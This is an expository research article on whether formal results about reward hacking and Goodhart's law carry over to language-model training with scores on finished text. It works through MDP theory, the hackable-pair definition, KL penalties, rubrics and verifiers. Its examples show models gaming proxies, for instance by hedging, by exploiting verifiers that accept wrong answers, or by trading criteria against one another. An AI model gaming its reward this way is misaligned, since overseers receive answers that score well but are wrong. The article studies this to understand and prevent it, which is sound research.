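# Do formal results on reward hacking and Goodhart's law apply to rewards on finished text?

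## How writing a response is modelled as a decision process

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. The reward that people can compute is usually an imperfect substitute for what they want, so a system can earn a high reward while doing the intended job badly. Researchers call this reward hacking and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone optimises for it. Most theorems on the subject concern an agent that moves through the states of an environment, as a robot moves through a building, and receives rewards along the way. A language model in training instead writes a response piece by piece, changing only the text, and receives a single score at the end. What do the theorems imply when the reward is a score on finished text?

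### Decision processes in general

The theorems share a formal model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of a policy, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The aim of training is to find a policy with a high expected return, $J(\pi)$.

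Much of the theory works with the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)\Big], \qquad J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The second identity is useful because it shows that expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, whatever the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses this identity, with occupancy measures called "visit counts", to compare two rewards on the same environment and to examine whether some change of policy raises return under one and lowers it under the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from the same identity.

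### Text as a tree of prefixes

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, state the token-level MDP in full. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token with certainty. The episode ends when the model chooses a special end token. That final action has reward $R(x,y)$, the score of the whole response $y$, and every earlier action has reward zero. A model might never choose the end token in this set-up, so Han and Hu assume that generation stops with probability one. In practice, developers guarantee that it stops by capping the response's length.

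The reward is normally not discounted. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, already set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 when they trained GPT-2 models at OpenAI. With $\gamma=0.99$, the score on a 1,000-token response would shrink by a factor of more than 20,000, and training would mostly teach the model to write short responses.

A robot can reach the same spot by many routes. A text prefix has only one route, because the state is the list of tokens and the list records its own history. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, calls this property history-injectivity. It makes the states into a tree, with the prompt at the root and the finished responses at the leaves. (Two different token lists can spell the same string. They count as two responses here, even if a grader that reads only the string scores them alike.)

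The tree gives a close match between policies and probability distributions over responses. In one direction, multiply the next-token probabilities along the path to a response, and the product is the probability of that response. The products sum to one because each next-token distribution does, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes. In the other direction, start from any distribution over responses. At each prefix, set the probability of the next token to

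$$\pi(a \mid s)=\frac{\text{total probability of responses that begin with } s \text{ and then } a}{\text{total probability of responses that begin with } s}.$$

When the fractions along a path are multiplied, the numerators and denominators cancel, leaving the desired probability of the response. So for each prompt, every distribution over responses has a policy that produces it. That policy is unique except at prefixes that never occur, where the fraction is zero over zero and the policy can be anything without affecting the output.

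Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and every response is exactly two tokens long. There are three internal states (the prompt alone, the prompt plus A, and the prompt plus B) and four possible responses. Let $p$ be the probability that the first token is A, $q$ the probability that the second token is A when the first is A, and $r$ the probability that the second token is A when the first is B.

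| Response | Probability | With $p=0.5,\ q=0.8,\ r=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| AA | $pq$ | 0.4 |
| AB | $p(1-q)$ | 0.1 |
| BA | $(1-p)r$ | 0.2 |
| BB | $(1-p)(1-r)$ | 0.3 |

The policy has three free parameters, and so does the distribution, because its four probabilities must sum to one. The right-hand column determines the policy, since $p = 0.4+0.1$, $q = 0.4/0.5$ and $r = 0.2/0.5$. The counts also agree for $V$ tokens and any fixed length $T$. The distribution covers $V^T$ responses, so it has $V^T-1$ free parameters. The policy has $V-1$ free parameters at each of $(V^T-1)/(V-1)$ internal states, which also gives $V^T-1$.

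This statement covers all conceivable policies. But a real network has a fixed number of weights shared across every prompt, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that such a network may be unable to represent a given target distribution.

### The score and its sources

With no discounting, the occupancy measure of a final action is simply the probability of the response it completes. Everything else in the sum has zero reward, so for a fixed prompt

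$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y),$$

and the full objective averages this over prompts. Expected return is linear in the response probabilities. It is not linear in the token probabilities, and the difference can catch people out. Suppose only AA earns a reward of 1. One policy always writes AB ($p=1$, $q=0$). Another always starts with B ($p=0$) but would write A after A if it ever got there ($q=1$). Both have return zero. An equal mixture of their response distributions also has return zero, but a policy with the average of their token probabilities writes AA a quarter of the time.

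The score $R(x,y)$ can come from several kinds of grader. A learned reward model is a network trained on judgements of responses. Ziegler and colleagues had people choose the best of four texts and trained the network to predict their choice, though pairwise comparisons are now more common. A verifier automatically checks a response, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known one or running unit tests on code, and returns 1 or 0. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also lists language models that act as judges.

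Rubric rewards often rely on such a judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric rewards to extend training to medicine and science questions that have no simple answer key. In the formula of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each prompt has its own list of criteria, with positive weights for good properties and negative weights for bad ones. The judge decides whether the response has each property. The reward is calculated by adding the weights of the good properties present to the absolute weights of the bad ones absent, then dividing the sum by the total absolute weight of all the criteria. Suppose a medical rubric has weights of 3 for the right diagnosis, 1 for plain language and −1 for an invented citation. A response that gives the right diagnosis in jargon, with no invented citation, scores $(3+0+1)/5=0.8$.

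Some graders are random, so the same response may pass once and fail the next time. Expected return averages over the grader's randomness as well as the policy's, so each response contributes only its mean score. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a noisy verifier by the rate at which it rejects correct responses and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If those rates are 10% and 20%, every policy has the same expected return as it would under a grader that always gives 0.9 to a correct response and 0.2 to a wrong one. This holds only if the grader's error rates on a given response stay the same as the policy changes.

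It also covers only the expected return. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Noise changes that standard deviation, and therefore the size of the update, even when the mean scores are the same.

### The KL penalty and best-of-n

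Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it partly to keep the policy in the region where their reward model was valid, and partly to keep the text coherent and varied. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show the usual implementation, which charges each token its own log-ratio. That puts non-zero rewards on early tokens, but the log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, so the objective is the same.

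Among all distributions over responses, exactly one maximises this objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is exponential tilting, which multiplies each reference probability by an exponential in the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser of the objective. Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

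In the two-token example, suppose the reference policy gives each response probability 0.25, and AA has a reward of 1 while the others have 0. The optimal policy gives AA a probability of 0.48 at $\beta=1$ and 0.71 at $\beta=0.5$, and the other three responses remain equally likely in both cases. For any positive $\beta$, a response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that with no penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses, even if the reward is perfect and people would have liked some variety.

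Best-of-n applies the same kind of pressure without training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if no two responses have the same score, a response $y$ is selected with probability $F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$. $F(y)$ is the probability that one reference sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. With four equally likely responses and $n=4$, the best one is selected with probability $1-0.75^4\approx 0.68$.

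Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which papers commonly state as its exact value. In the four-response case the bound is 0.64 and the true value is 0.59, so the error is small. But with two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. Random graders also need more careful treatment here than under the KL penalty, because best-of-n selects on the score drawn and so favours responses that happened to draw high scores.

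### One choice among whole responses

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue roughly, in *RL in Name Only?*, that modelling a response token by token seems to add little if the prompt fixes the situation and one score settles the outcome. They single out the assumptions that the state is just the sequence of past actions and that the algorithm spreads a terminal reward evenly over all tokens. Together, they argue, these reduce the problem to a contextual bandit, a one-step decision in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), picks one option (a whole response, assembled token by token) and receives a reward.

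They also argue that GRPO amounts to filtered supervised fine-tuning, in which a verifier sorts sampled responses and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B reached 91.5% with their filtered method and 92.1% with GRPO. The results differed more for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH-500. It scored 40.8% before training, 49.4% after filtered training and 34.0% after GRPO. The algebra is also approximate, because it drops the KL penalty and GRPO's limit on large updates. In addition, the filtered method gives correct and wrong responses equal weight, whereas GRPO's weights vary with the success rate.

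Each policy has the same expected return whether writing a response is modelled as a tree or as a bandit, and both models allow the same distributions over responses. A theorem about the tree that concerns only which returns are achievable therefore also holds for the bandit.

This depends on the transitions being deterministic. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) contains a two-step example with random transitions in which the best policy that reacts to events earns 1, and any policy that fixes its whole sequence in advance earns 0.5. Conversations and tool use also have random transitions. If the context records every tool output, the states still form a tree, as Siboni notes, but the policy no longer controls every branch, so it cannot produce every possible distribution over transcripts.

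The bandit picture becomes unreliable for gradients. In the earlier example of a uniform policy on two tokens, suppose only AA earns a reward of 1 and the policy takes one small gradient step. In a bandit with a separate adjustable logit (an unnormalised log-probability) for each response, the probability of AA rises and the other three fall equally. With logits on tokens, AA rises, BA and BB fall, and AB is unchanged to first order. AB shares its first token with AA, so the push towards A at the first position cancels the push away from B at the second. Both learners have the same formula for return and the same optimum, but they reach it by different paths. In a real network, responses share parameters far more extensively.

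Reusing old samples adds a further gap. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another standard algorithm, corrects for changes in the policy one token at a time, but not for the change in the probability of the tokens before it. Han and Hu show that token-level correction follows the gradient of a substitute objective, while correcting for the whole response targets the true objective but has very high variance on long texts. Siboni compared two policies that had drifted well apart, in a test with four possible tokens and responses of length six. PPO's direction had a cosine of only 0.20 with the true gradient, where 1 means perfect agreement. Real training steps usually involve less drift.

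Credit assignment, the question of which tokens deserve the reward, also depends more on the algorithm than on the decision process. Giving every token equal credit is not in itself an error, because multiplying each token's gradient term by the full score of the response gives a noisy estimate that is correct on average. GRPO's standard form also divides by the length of the response, so a wrong response twice as long receives half the penalty per token. Samineni and colleagues believe this is why wrong answers grew longer when they trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. *SPPO* (2026) instead adopts the bandit view deliberately, and trains its value estimate to predict only whether the model will solve the prompt.

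## When a proxy counts as hackable

Much of the later theory builds on one definition of reward hacking, or argues with it. The definition comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) published at the NeurIPS conference as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected true return and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for its expected proxy return. The two rewards form a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

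$$\tilde J(\pi')>\tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi).$$

If the set contains no such policies, the pair of rewards is unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so a change that raises the proxy return and leaves the true return unchanged does not make the pair hackable. Swapping the two rewards makes no difference. Skalse and colleagues left the training algorithm out of the definition because researchers understand deep reinforcement learning too poorly to predict which policies a run will pass through.

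Equivalent and trivial proxies are both unhackable, but for uninteresting reasons. An equivalent proxy ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, and a trivial proxy gives all policies the same return. Between these extremes, a natural candidate for a useful unhackable proxy is what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification. It never reverses a strict ranking of two policies, keeps every tie, and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie, as a pass mark does when it treats two different passing percentages alike.

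### Large policy sets

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable, whatever the transitions, if the policy set contains an open set. This means that the policy set includes some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of its action probabilities. The theorem covers the set of all policies. It also covers two smaller sets that might seem safer: policies whose return is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best, and policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

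For text and a single prompt, a plot is enough to prove this. Each response is a point, with its true reward on the horizontal axis and its proxy reward on the vertical axis. A policy's two returns are the average of these points, weighted by the response probabilities, so the policies together fill the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. If the shape has any area, a small move up and to the left from a point inside it raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A small open set of policies is enough, because small changes to a policy that gives every response some probability can move its two returns in every direction on the plot.

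The pair can be unhackable only if all the points lie on one line. If the line slopes upwards, the proxy equals $a$ times the true reward plus $b$, with $a>0$, so the two rewards are equivalent. A horizontal or vertical line makes one of the rewards trivial, and a downward slope reverses every ranking. So a reward for correct code is hackable relative to a true reward that also counts readability, unless readability follows correctness exactly.

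Skalse and colleagues have a short proof of their own, but only for policies that can remember the past. Suppose a non-trivial pair is unhackable. Then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. A mixture of the two tosses a coin before the episode, then follows the best policy on heads, which has probability $\lambda$, and the worst on tails. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy matches the mixture's true return at some $\lambda=\alpha$ and its proxy return at some $\lambda=\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them beats that policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. So $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy, and the rewards are equivalent.

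An agent that mixes two policies by flipping a coin at the start has to remember the result, but a stationary policy, the ordinary kind, depends only on the current state. Suppose an agent starts at a random point in a corridor and mixes "always go left" with "always go right". With the coin, it picks one direction and sticks to it. If we average the action probabilities instead, it chooses again at every step and behaves quite differently. Skalse and colleagues therefore use a longer, topological proof for stationary policies.

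In text, the prefix supplies the memory. If one policy always writes AA and the other always writes BB, the first token shows how the coin landed. In general, the coin toss gives a distribution over responses, and on the tree of prefixes every such distribution has a stationary policy that produces it, so the short proof goes through. (In other discounted MDPs, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as the mixture and hence the same returns, which rescues the argument there too. But it can behave differently from the mixture. In text the two match response by response.)

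Theorem 1 still applies under a KL limit. Suppose developers allow only policies within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from a reference policy that gives every response some probability. The divergence is zero at the reference and changes continuously around it, so the limit permits every policy close enough to the reference. The permitted set therefore contains an open set, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The KL limit does restrict how much true return can be lost. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.02 keeps the true return within 0.1 of the reference's, by Pinsker's inequality, which bounds how far probabilities can shift for a given KL divergence. If the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, so that some responses have zero probability, the same reasoning applies to the responses that remain.

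### Finite policy sets

With finitely many policies, the result reverses, and every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it (Theorem 2). The proof gradually turns the true reward into its negative, so some strict ranking between two policies must eventually fail. When this first happens, the two policies are tied, and the reward at that point is the proxy. The theorem covers deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt, because they form a finite set once response length has a cap.

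*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this theorem. If the occupancy measures of all the policies lie on a single line, every ranking becomes a tie at once, and the proxy is trivial. The simplest case is a set of two policies, which has only one pair to rank. The corrected theorem excludes such sets.

A simplification must keep every tie between policies. Each tie fixes a direction in the space of occupancy measures along which the proxy must stay constant. Theorem 3 shows that a non-trivial simplification exists exactly when these directions span at least two fewer dimensions than the differences among all the policies do.

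For one prompt and deterministic policies, a simplification exists only if the true reward takes at least three different values. With three values, a proxy can merge two and still separate them from the third. With only two, such as correct and incorrect, merging them gives every output the same reward. The paper's dimension count is too generous by one, which is why its Corollary 3 states that a simplification exists for any set of two or more policies with different returns, a claim that fails when the set has exactly two policies.

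### Same ranking, different gaps

Suppose three answers to a question have true scores of 0, 0.4 and 1 and proxy scores of 0, 0.6 and 1, so both scores rank the answers identically. A policy that tosses a coin between the best and worst answers has a return of 0.5 on both scores. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a proxy return of 0.6 and a true return of 0.4, so switching to it raises the proxy return by 0.1 and lowers the true return by 0.1. A proxy that ranks every answer correctly can therefore still be hackable if policies can randomise, because the returns of randomised policies depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

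This matters when the model cannot find the best answer, even though that answer is best on both scores. Suppose the middle answer is a hedge and the model's firm guesses are right half the time. A policy that always guesses right is possible in theory, but the model cannot distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. In practice it can only guess or hedge, and hedging earns the higher proxy return.

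### Rubrics with the wrong weights

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with true weights of 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy weights each one at 1. A response that meets only the third criterion has a true score of 3 and a proxy score of 1. A response that meets only the first two has a true score of 2.5 and a proxy score of 2. Replacing the first response with the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true score, with no randomness involved.

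The weights come from an example in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* about a robot that cleans three rooms. If the third weight is 2 instead of 3, the pair becomes unhackable for deterministic policies, because any two rooms are then worth more than any single room. The pair is still hackable if policies can sample their outputs. A policy that always meets only the third criterion has a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1. A policy that meets the first two criteria 60% of the time, and none otherwise, has a lower true return of 1.5 but a higher proxy return of 1.2.

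People who work on rubrics have found the same trade. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a case where minor stylistic criteria outweigh factual correctness when all criteria have equal weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it compensation when a response misses a critical criterion but recovers the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

Weighting criteria by importance, the obvious fix, seems to work less well than one would hope. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared a benchmark's official weights with equal weights in ten settings. The official weights gave a worse test score in four settings and made no difference in two. Weights learned from labelled data did better in nine of the ten. One reason is that a weight affects the ranking only through differences between responses on that criterion, so a heavily weighted criterion that every response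 meets has no effect.

A criterion missing from the rubric has zero weight in the proxy, even if it matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested a model trained on medical rubrics with a strong verifier. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same class of models, working without the rubric, preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. If the judgement without a rubric is the true reward, the original and trained models resemble the two policies in the definition, though only loosely, because these figures are percentages of prompts won and the definition compares average scores.

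Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, observed this trade-off within a single rubric score. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on chat rubrics. Its total reward kept rising while its scores on conciseness criteria steadily fell. The total is a weighted average, so aspects of quality with many or heavily weighted criteria dominate it. When Xia and colleagues changed the training signal so that each aspect counted equally, the total rubric reward rose about as fast as before, but the score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, averaged 72.5 late in training instead of 67.4. So two policies with almost the same proxy return differed noticeably on an outside measure.

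### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Correct answers have a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. Wrong answers it accepts have a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1, and wrong answers it rejects have 0 for both.

With one prompt and deterministic policies, this pair is unhackable. The proxy return rises only when the policy switches from a rejected answer to an accepted one, and the true return cannot fall then because it was already zero. Switching from the correct answer to an accepted error reduces the true return to zero but leaves the proxy return unchanged, so the definition does not count the switch as hacking.

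Adding a second prompt can make the proxy hackable, for example when the two prompts are equally common and the verifier accepts some wrong answer on each. A policy that answers one prompt correctly and gives a rejected answer to the other has a return of 0.5 on both rewards. A policy that gives an accepted wrong answer to both prompts has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 0. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer on only one prompt, deterministic policies can hack the proxy only when that prompt is the more common one. They do so by switching from a correct answer to the accepted wrong answer on that prompt, and from a rejected answer to a correct one on the rarer prompt. If policies can sample their answers, the proxy is hackable even with a single prompt. Switching from a policy that is correct half the time and rejected half the time to one that always gives the accepted wrong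 answer raises the proxy return from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the true return from 0.5 to 0.

Real training uses many prompts and sampled responses, so a verifier that accepts some wrong answers is hackable in practice. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies the definition this way, with the acceptance rate as the proxy return and the rate of correct answers as the true return.

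Even when a proxy ranks answers correctly within each prompt, a trade between prompts can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the proxy equals the true reward on the first but only half the true reward on the second. A change that raises the success rate by 40 percentage points on the first prompt and lowers it by 60 on the second raises the proxy return by 0.05 and lowers the true return by 0.1. A model with unlimited capacity could improve on both prompts at once, but a network that uses the same weights for every prompt might have to trade one against the other.

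### Networks cannot reach every policy

Theorem 1 needs an open set of policies, and the policies a real network can produce probably do not form one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two-token responses to a single prompt already have about 10 billion free probabilities, more than the 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B. The policies such a network can produce form a thin surface inside the space of all policies, and most small changes to one of them give a policy the network cannot produce.

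Training can move through a much smaller set than that. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted only 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and raised its accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 76% to 91%. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, so they have at most $2^{208}$ settings. The policy set is therefore finite, as it is for any network stored on a computer, and Theorem 2 applies. But the theorem shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, which is no reason to think that the developers' proxy is one.

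On an infinite policy set with no open subset, a proxy may or may not be hackable. Skalse and colleagues take three policies, A, B and C, in descending order of true return, and a proxy that ranks A first and ties B with C. The proxy is unhackable on the set made up of A and all mixtures of B with C. Adding the mixtures of A with C makes it hackable, because a policy that is nearly all C, with a little A, beats B on the proxy but has a lower true return.

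A local test can replace the open-set condition. Let $\theta$ be the trainable parameters, and let $\tilde g$ and $g$ be the gradients of the proxy return and the true return with respect to $\theta$. If both are non-zero and do not point in exactly the same direction, take a small step along

$$v=\frac{\tilde g}{\lVert \tilde g\rVert}-\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

If $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients, the proxy return rises at the rate $\lVert\tilde g\rVert(1-\cos\varphi)$ and the true return falls at the rate $\lVert g\rVert(1-\cos\varphi)$, so the pair is hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the corresponding result for steps in policy space, and its argument also works for parameters because it uses only derivatives. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) builds a similar quantity, the "local hacking gain", from the proxy gradient minus a multiple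 of the correctness gradient.

With one trainable parameter, the gradients of the proxy and the true reward are single numbers, which could easily have the same sign everywhere. With 13 parameters, let alone billions, the gradients are very unlikely to point in exactly the same direction at every setting if the rewards differ in any way the network can express. So having few parameters removes the theorem's assumption but offers little protection against hacking. Even perfect alignment of the gradients would rule out hacking only in small steps. In the full policy space, it also forces the two rewards to be equivalent, but that proof relies on policies of equal return forming one connected region. This may not hold for network weights, in which case the two rewards could still rank two distant settings in opposite orders.

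Shared parameters can also create hacks that separate parameters would not. For example, a single weight might set the probability $p$ that a model takes a shortcut, whatever the prompt. On a third of prompts, the shortcut gives the correct answer and the model's usual method gives a wrong answer that the proxy rejects. On the rest, the usual method gives the correct answer and the shortcut gives a wrong answer that the proxy accepts. The proxy return is $(2+p)/3$ and the true return is $(2-p)/3$. Training on the proxy pushes $p$ towards 1, which lowers the true return towards $1/3$, half its value at $p=0$. With a separate weight for each prompt, training would not push the model towards the accepted errors, since they earn the same proxy reward as the correct answers.

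Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this kind of coupling in a small transformer trained on 64 multiplication problems, with one accepted wrong answer per problem. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, errors made up 2.5% of rewarded responses after training. When all 64 problems shared the same one, the average was 16%, though single runs ranged from 2% to 56%. Policies with separate parameters for each problem showed almost no difference between the two cases. Sharing parameters changed the result of training even though the transformer was not short of them, with 101,706 parameters for only 6,336 free response probabilities.

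### Is the definition too strict?

*Correlated Proxies* calls the requirement for unhackability "clearly too restrictive", because a proxy can meet it only by matching the true reward up to scaling. It instead proposes a definition based on correlation under a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition as the less strict of the two.

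Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, but defend it as a starting point for theory. Their main worry is that the definition is symmetric, so a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return makes a pair hackable even if training would never find that policy. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They make an exception for simple behaviours with low proxy and high true returns, which can appear early in training and build trust in the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true return. They also stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to produce hacking.

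Hacking is possible whenever the angle between the proxy and true gradients is above zero, but a small step along the proxy gradient lowers the true return only if that angle exceeds 90 degrees. In the example with scores of 0, 0.4 and 1, if each response has its own logit, a small proxy-gradient step never lowers the true return, whatever the starting policy. Plain gradient ascent therefore does not hack this pair of rewards, even though the pair is hackable.

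Some errors below the top of the ranking can still do harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training. A bad response that outscores the best one on the proxy can lead to hacking. A bad response can also do harm if its proxy reward lies between the policy's current average and the best response's, because the policy may stall near it.

Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals larger than some threshold, which is easy to calculate for text. Suppose both rewards are on the same scale, and a change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The gain and the loss then add up to the change in the average of proxy minus true reward. That change cannot exceed the spread of the difference, which is its largest value over all responses minus its smallest. So the gain and the loss cannot both be more than half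 the spread. For the three answers the spread is 0.2, and the coin-toss comparison reaches the limit, with a gain and a loss of 0.1 each. For a verifier that accepts errors the spread is 1, and the limit of 0.5 can also be reached. The original definition counts both proxies as hackable, although one allows reversals five times as large.

The definition can also be too lenient. With one prompt and deterministic policies, it counts a verifier as unhackable even though a policy can get a perfect proxy return and never be right. Pass-or-fail rewards often give right and wrong answers the same score, so a policy can drift from right answers to wrong ones without lowering its proxy return. For rewards on text, nearly every imperfect proxy counts as hackable, so developers learn little about a particular proxy from the label. Theorem 1 is more useful as a limit on what developers can expect. No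 imperfect reward is safe under every way of optimising it, so any assurance of safety has to come from how far training goes and in which direction.

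## When two rewards on text are equivalent

Theorem 1 implies that a non-trivial proxy for text is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward, meaning both rank every pair of policies the same way. Equivalent rewards can still take very different forms. For example, one might score each step of a proof and the other only the finished proof. Some training methods are also unaffected by reward changes that would alter the ranking of policies, because they use only part of the information in the reward.

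### Potential-based shaping

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add small bonuses to guide a learner towards a distant goal. A careless bonus can change what the learner ends up doing. If a robot earns a bonus for every step towards its goal and loses nothing for steps away from it, walking in circles can pay better than arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that avoids this. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ add

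$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The optimal policies stay the same. With no discounting, a robot that walks in a circle loses exactly as much potential as it gains.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. For text, we can assume more, because every transition appends the chosen token.

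Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, drew up a fuller classification. (Skalse also led the work on hackable pairs.) For each thing that one can compute from a reward, such as its set of optimal policies, they worked out which changes to the reward leave it the same. Besides potential shaping, the changes include:

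- positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number
- redistribution over next states, which alters the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average
- monotone changes, which replace each step's reward with an increasing function of it and keep zero at zero.

A monotone change applied to each step's reward can alter which of two returns is higher, because a return sums the rewards over many steps. For example, two steps worth 2 each return 4, which is more than a single step worth 3, but after squaring each reward the returns are 8 and 9.

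The proofs assume a discount factor below 1 and episodes that never end, so the discounted potential shrinks to zero over time. When the reward on text is undiscounted, something else must remove the final potential.

### Why only the total matters for text

Suppose a response $y$ has $T$ tokens, so that writing it passes through the prefixes $s_0=x, s_1,\dots,s_T=y$. Without discounting, the shaping terms cancel in pairs:

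$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(y)-\Phi(x).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero at every finished response, shaping lowers the total reward of every response to a prompt $x$ by the same amount, $\Phi(x)$. The prompts are the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

Let the potential $\Phi$ be minus the reward earned so far at each unfinished prefix, and zero at finished responses. After shaping, every token except the last earns zero, and the last earns the whole total. So for any token-by-token reward, there is a terminal reward that gives each policy the same return as the original.

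This works because each prefix has only one history. Suppose a robot can reach a door through either of two corridors, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. Beyond the door, the state no longer shows which corridor the robot took, so no later reward can account for the difference. A language agent could have the same problem if its software deletes or summarises old parts of its context.

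The condition at finished responses is essential, because on a tree every bonus is a difference of potentials, where the potential $\Phi(s)$ is the total bonus along the path to $s$. For example, a bonus of 100 for writing "banana" has this form, but it can change which response scores highest because its potential is 100 at some finished responses and zero at others.

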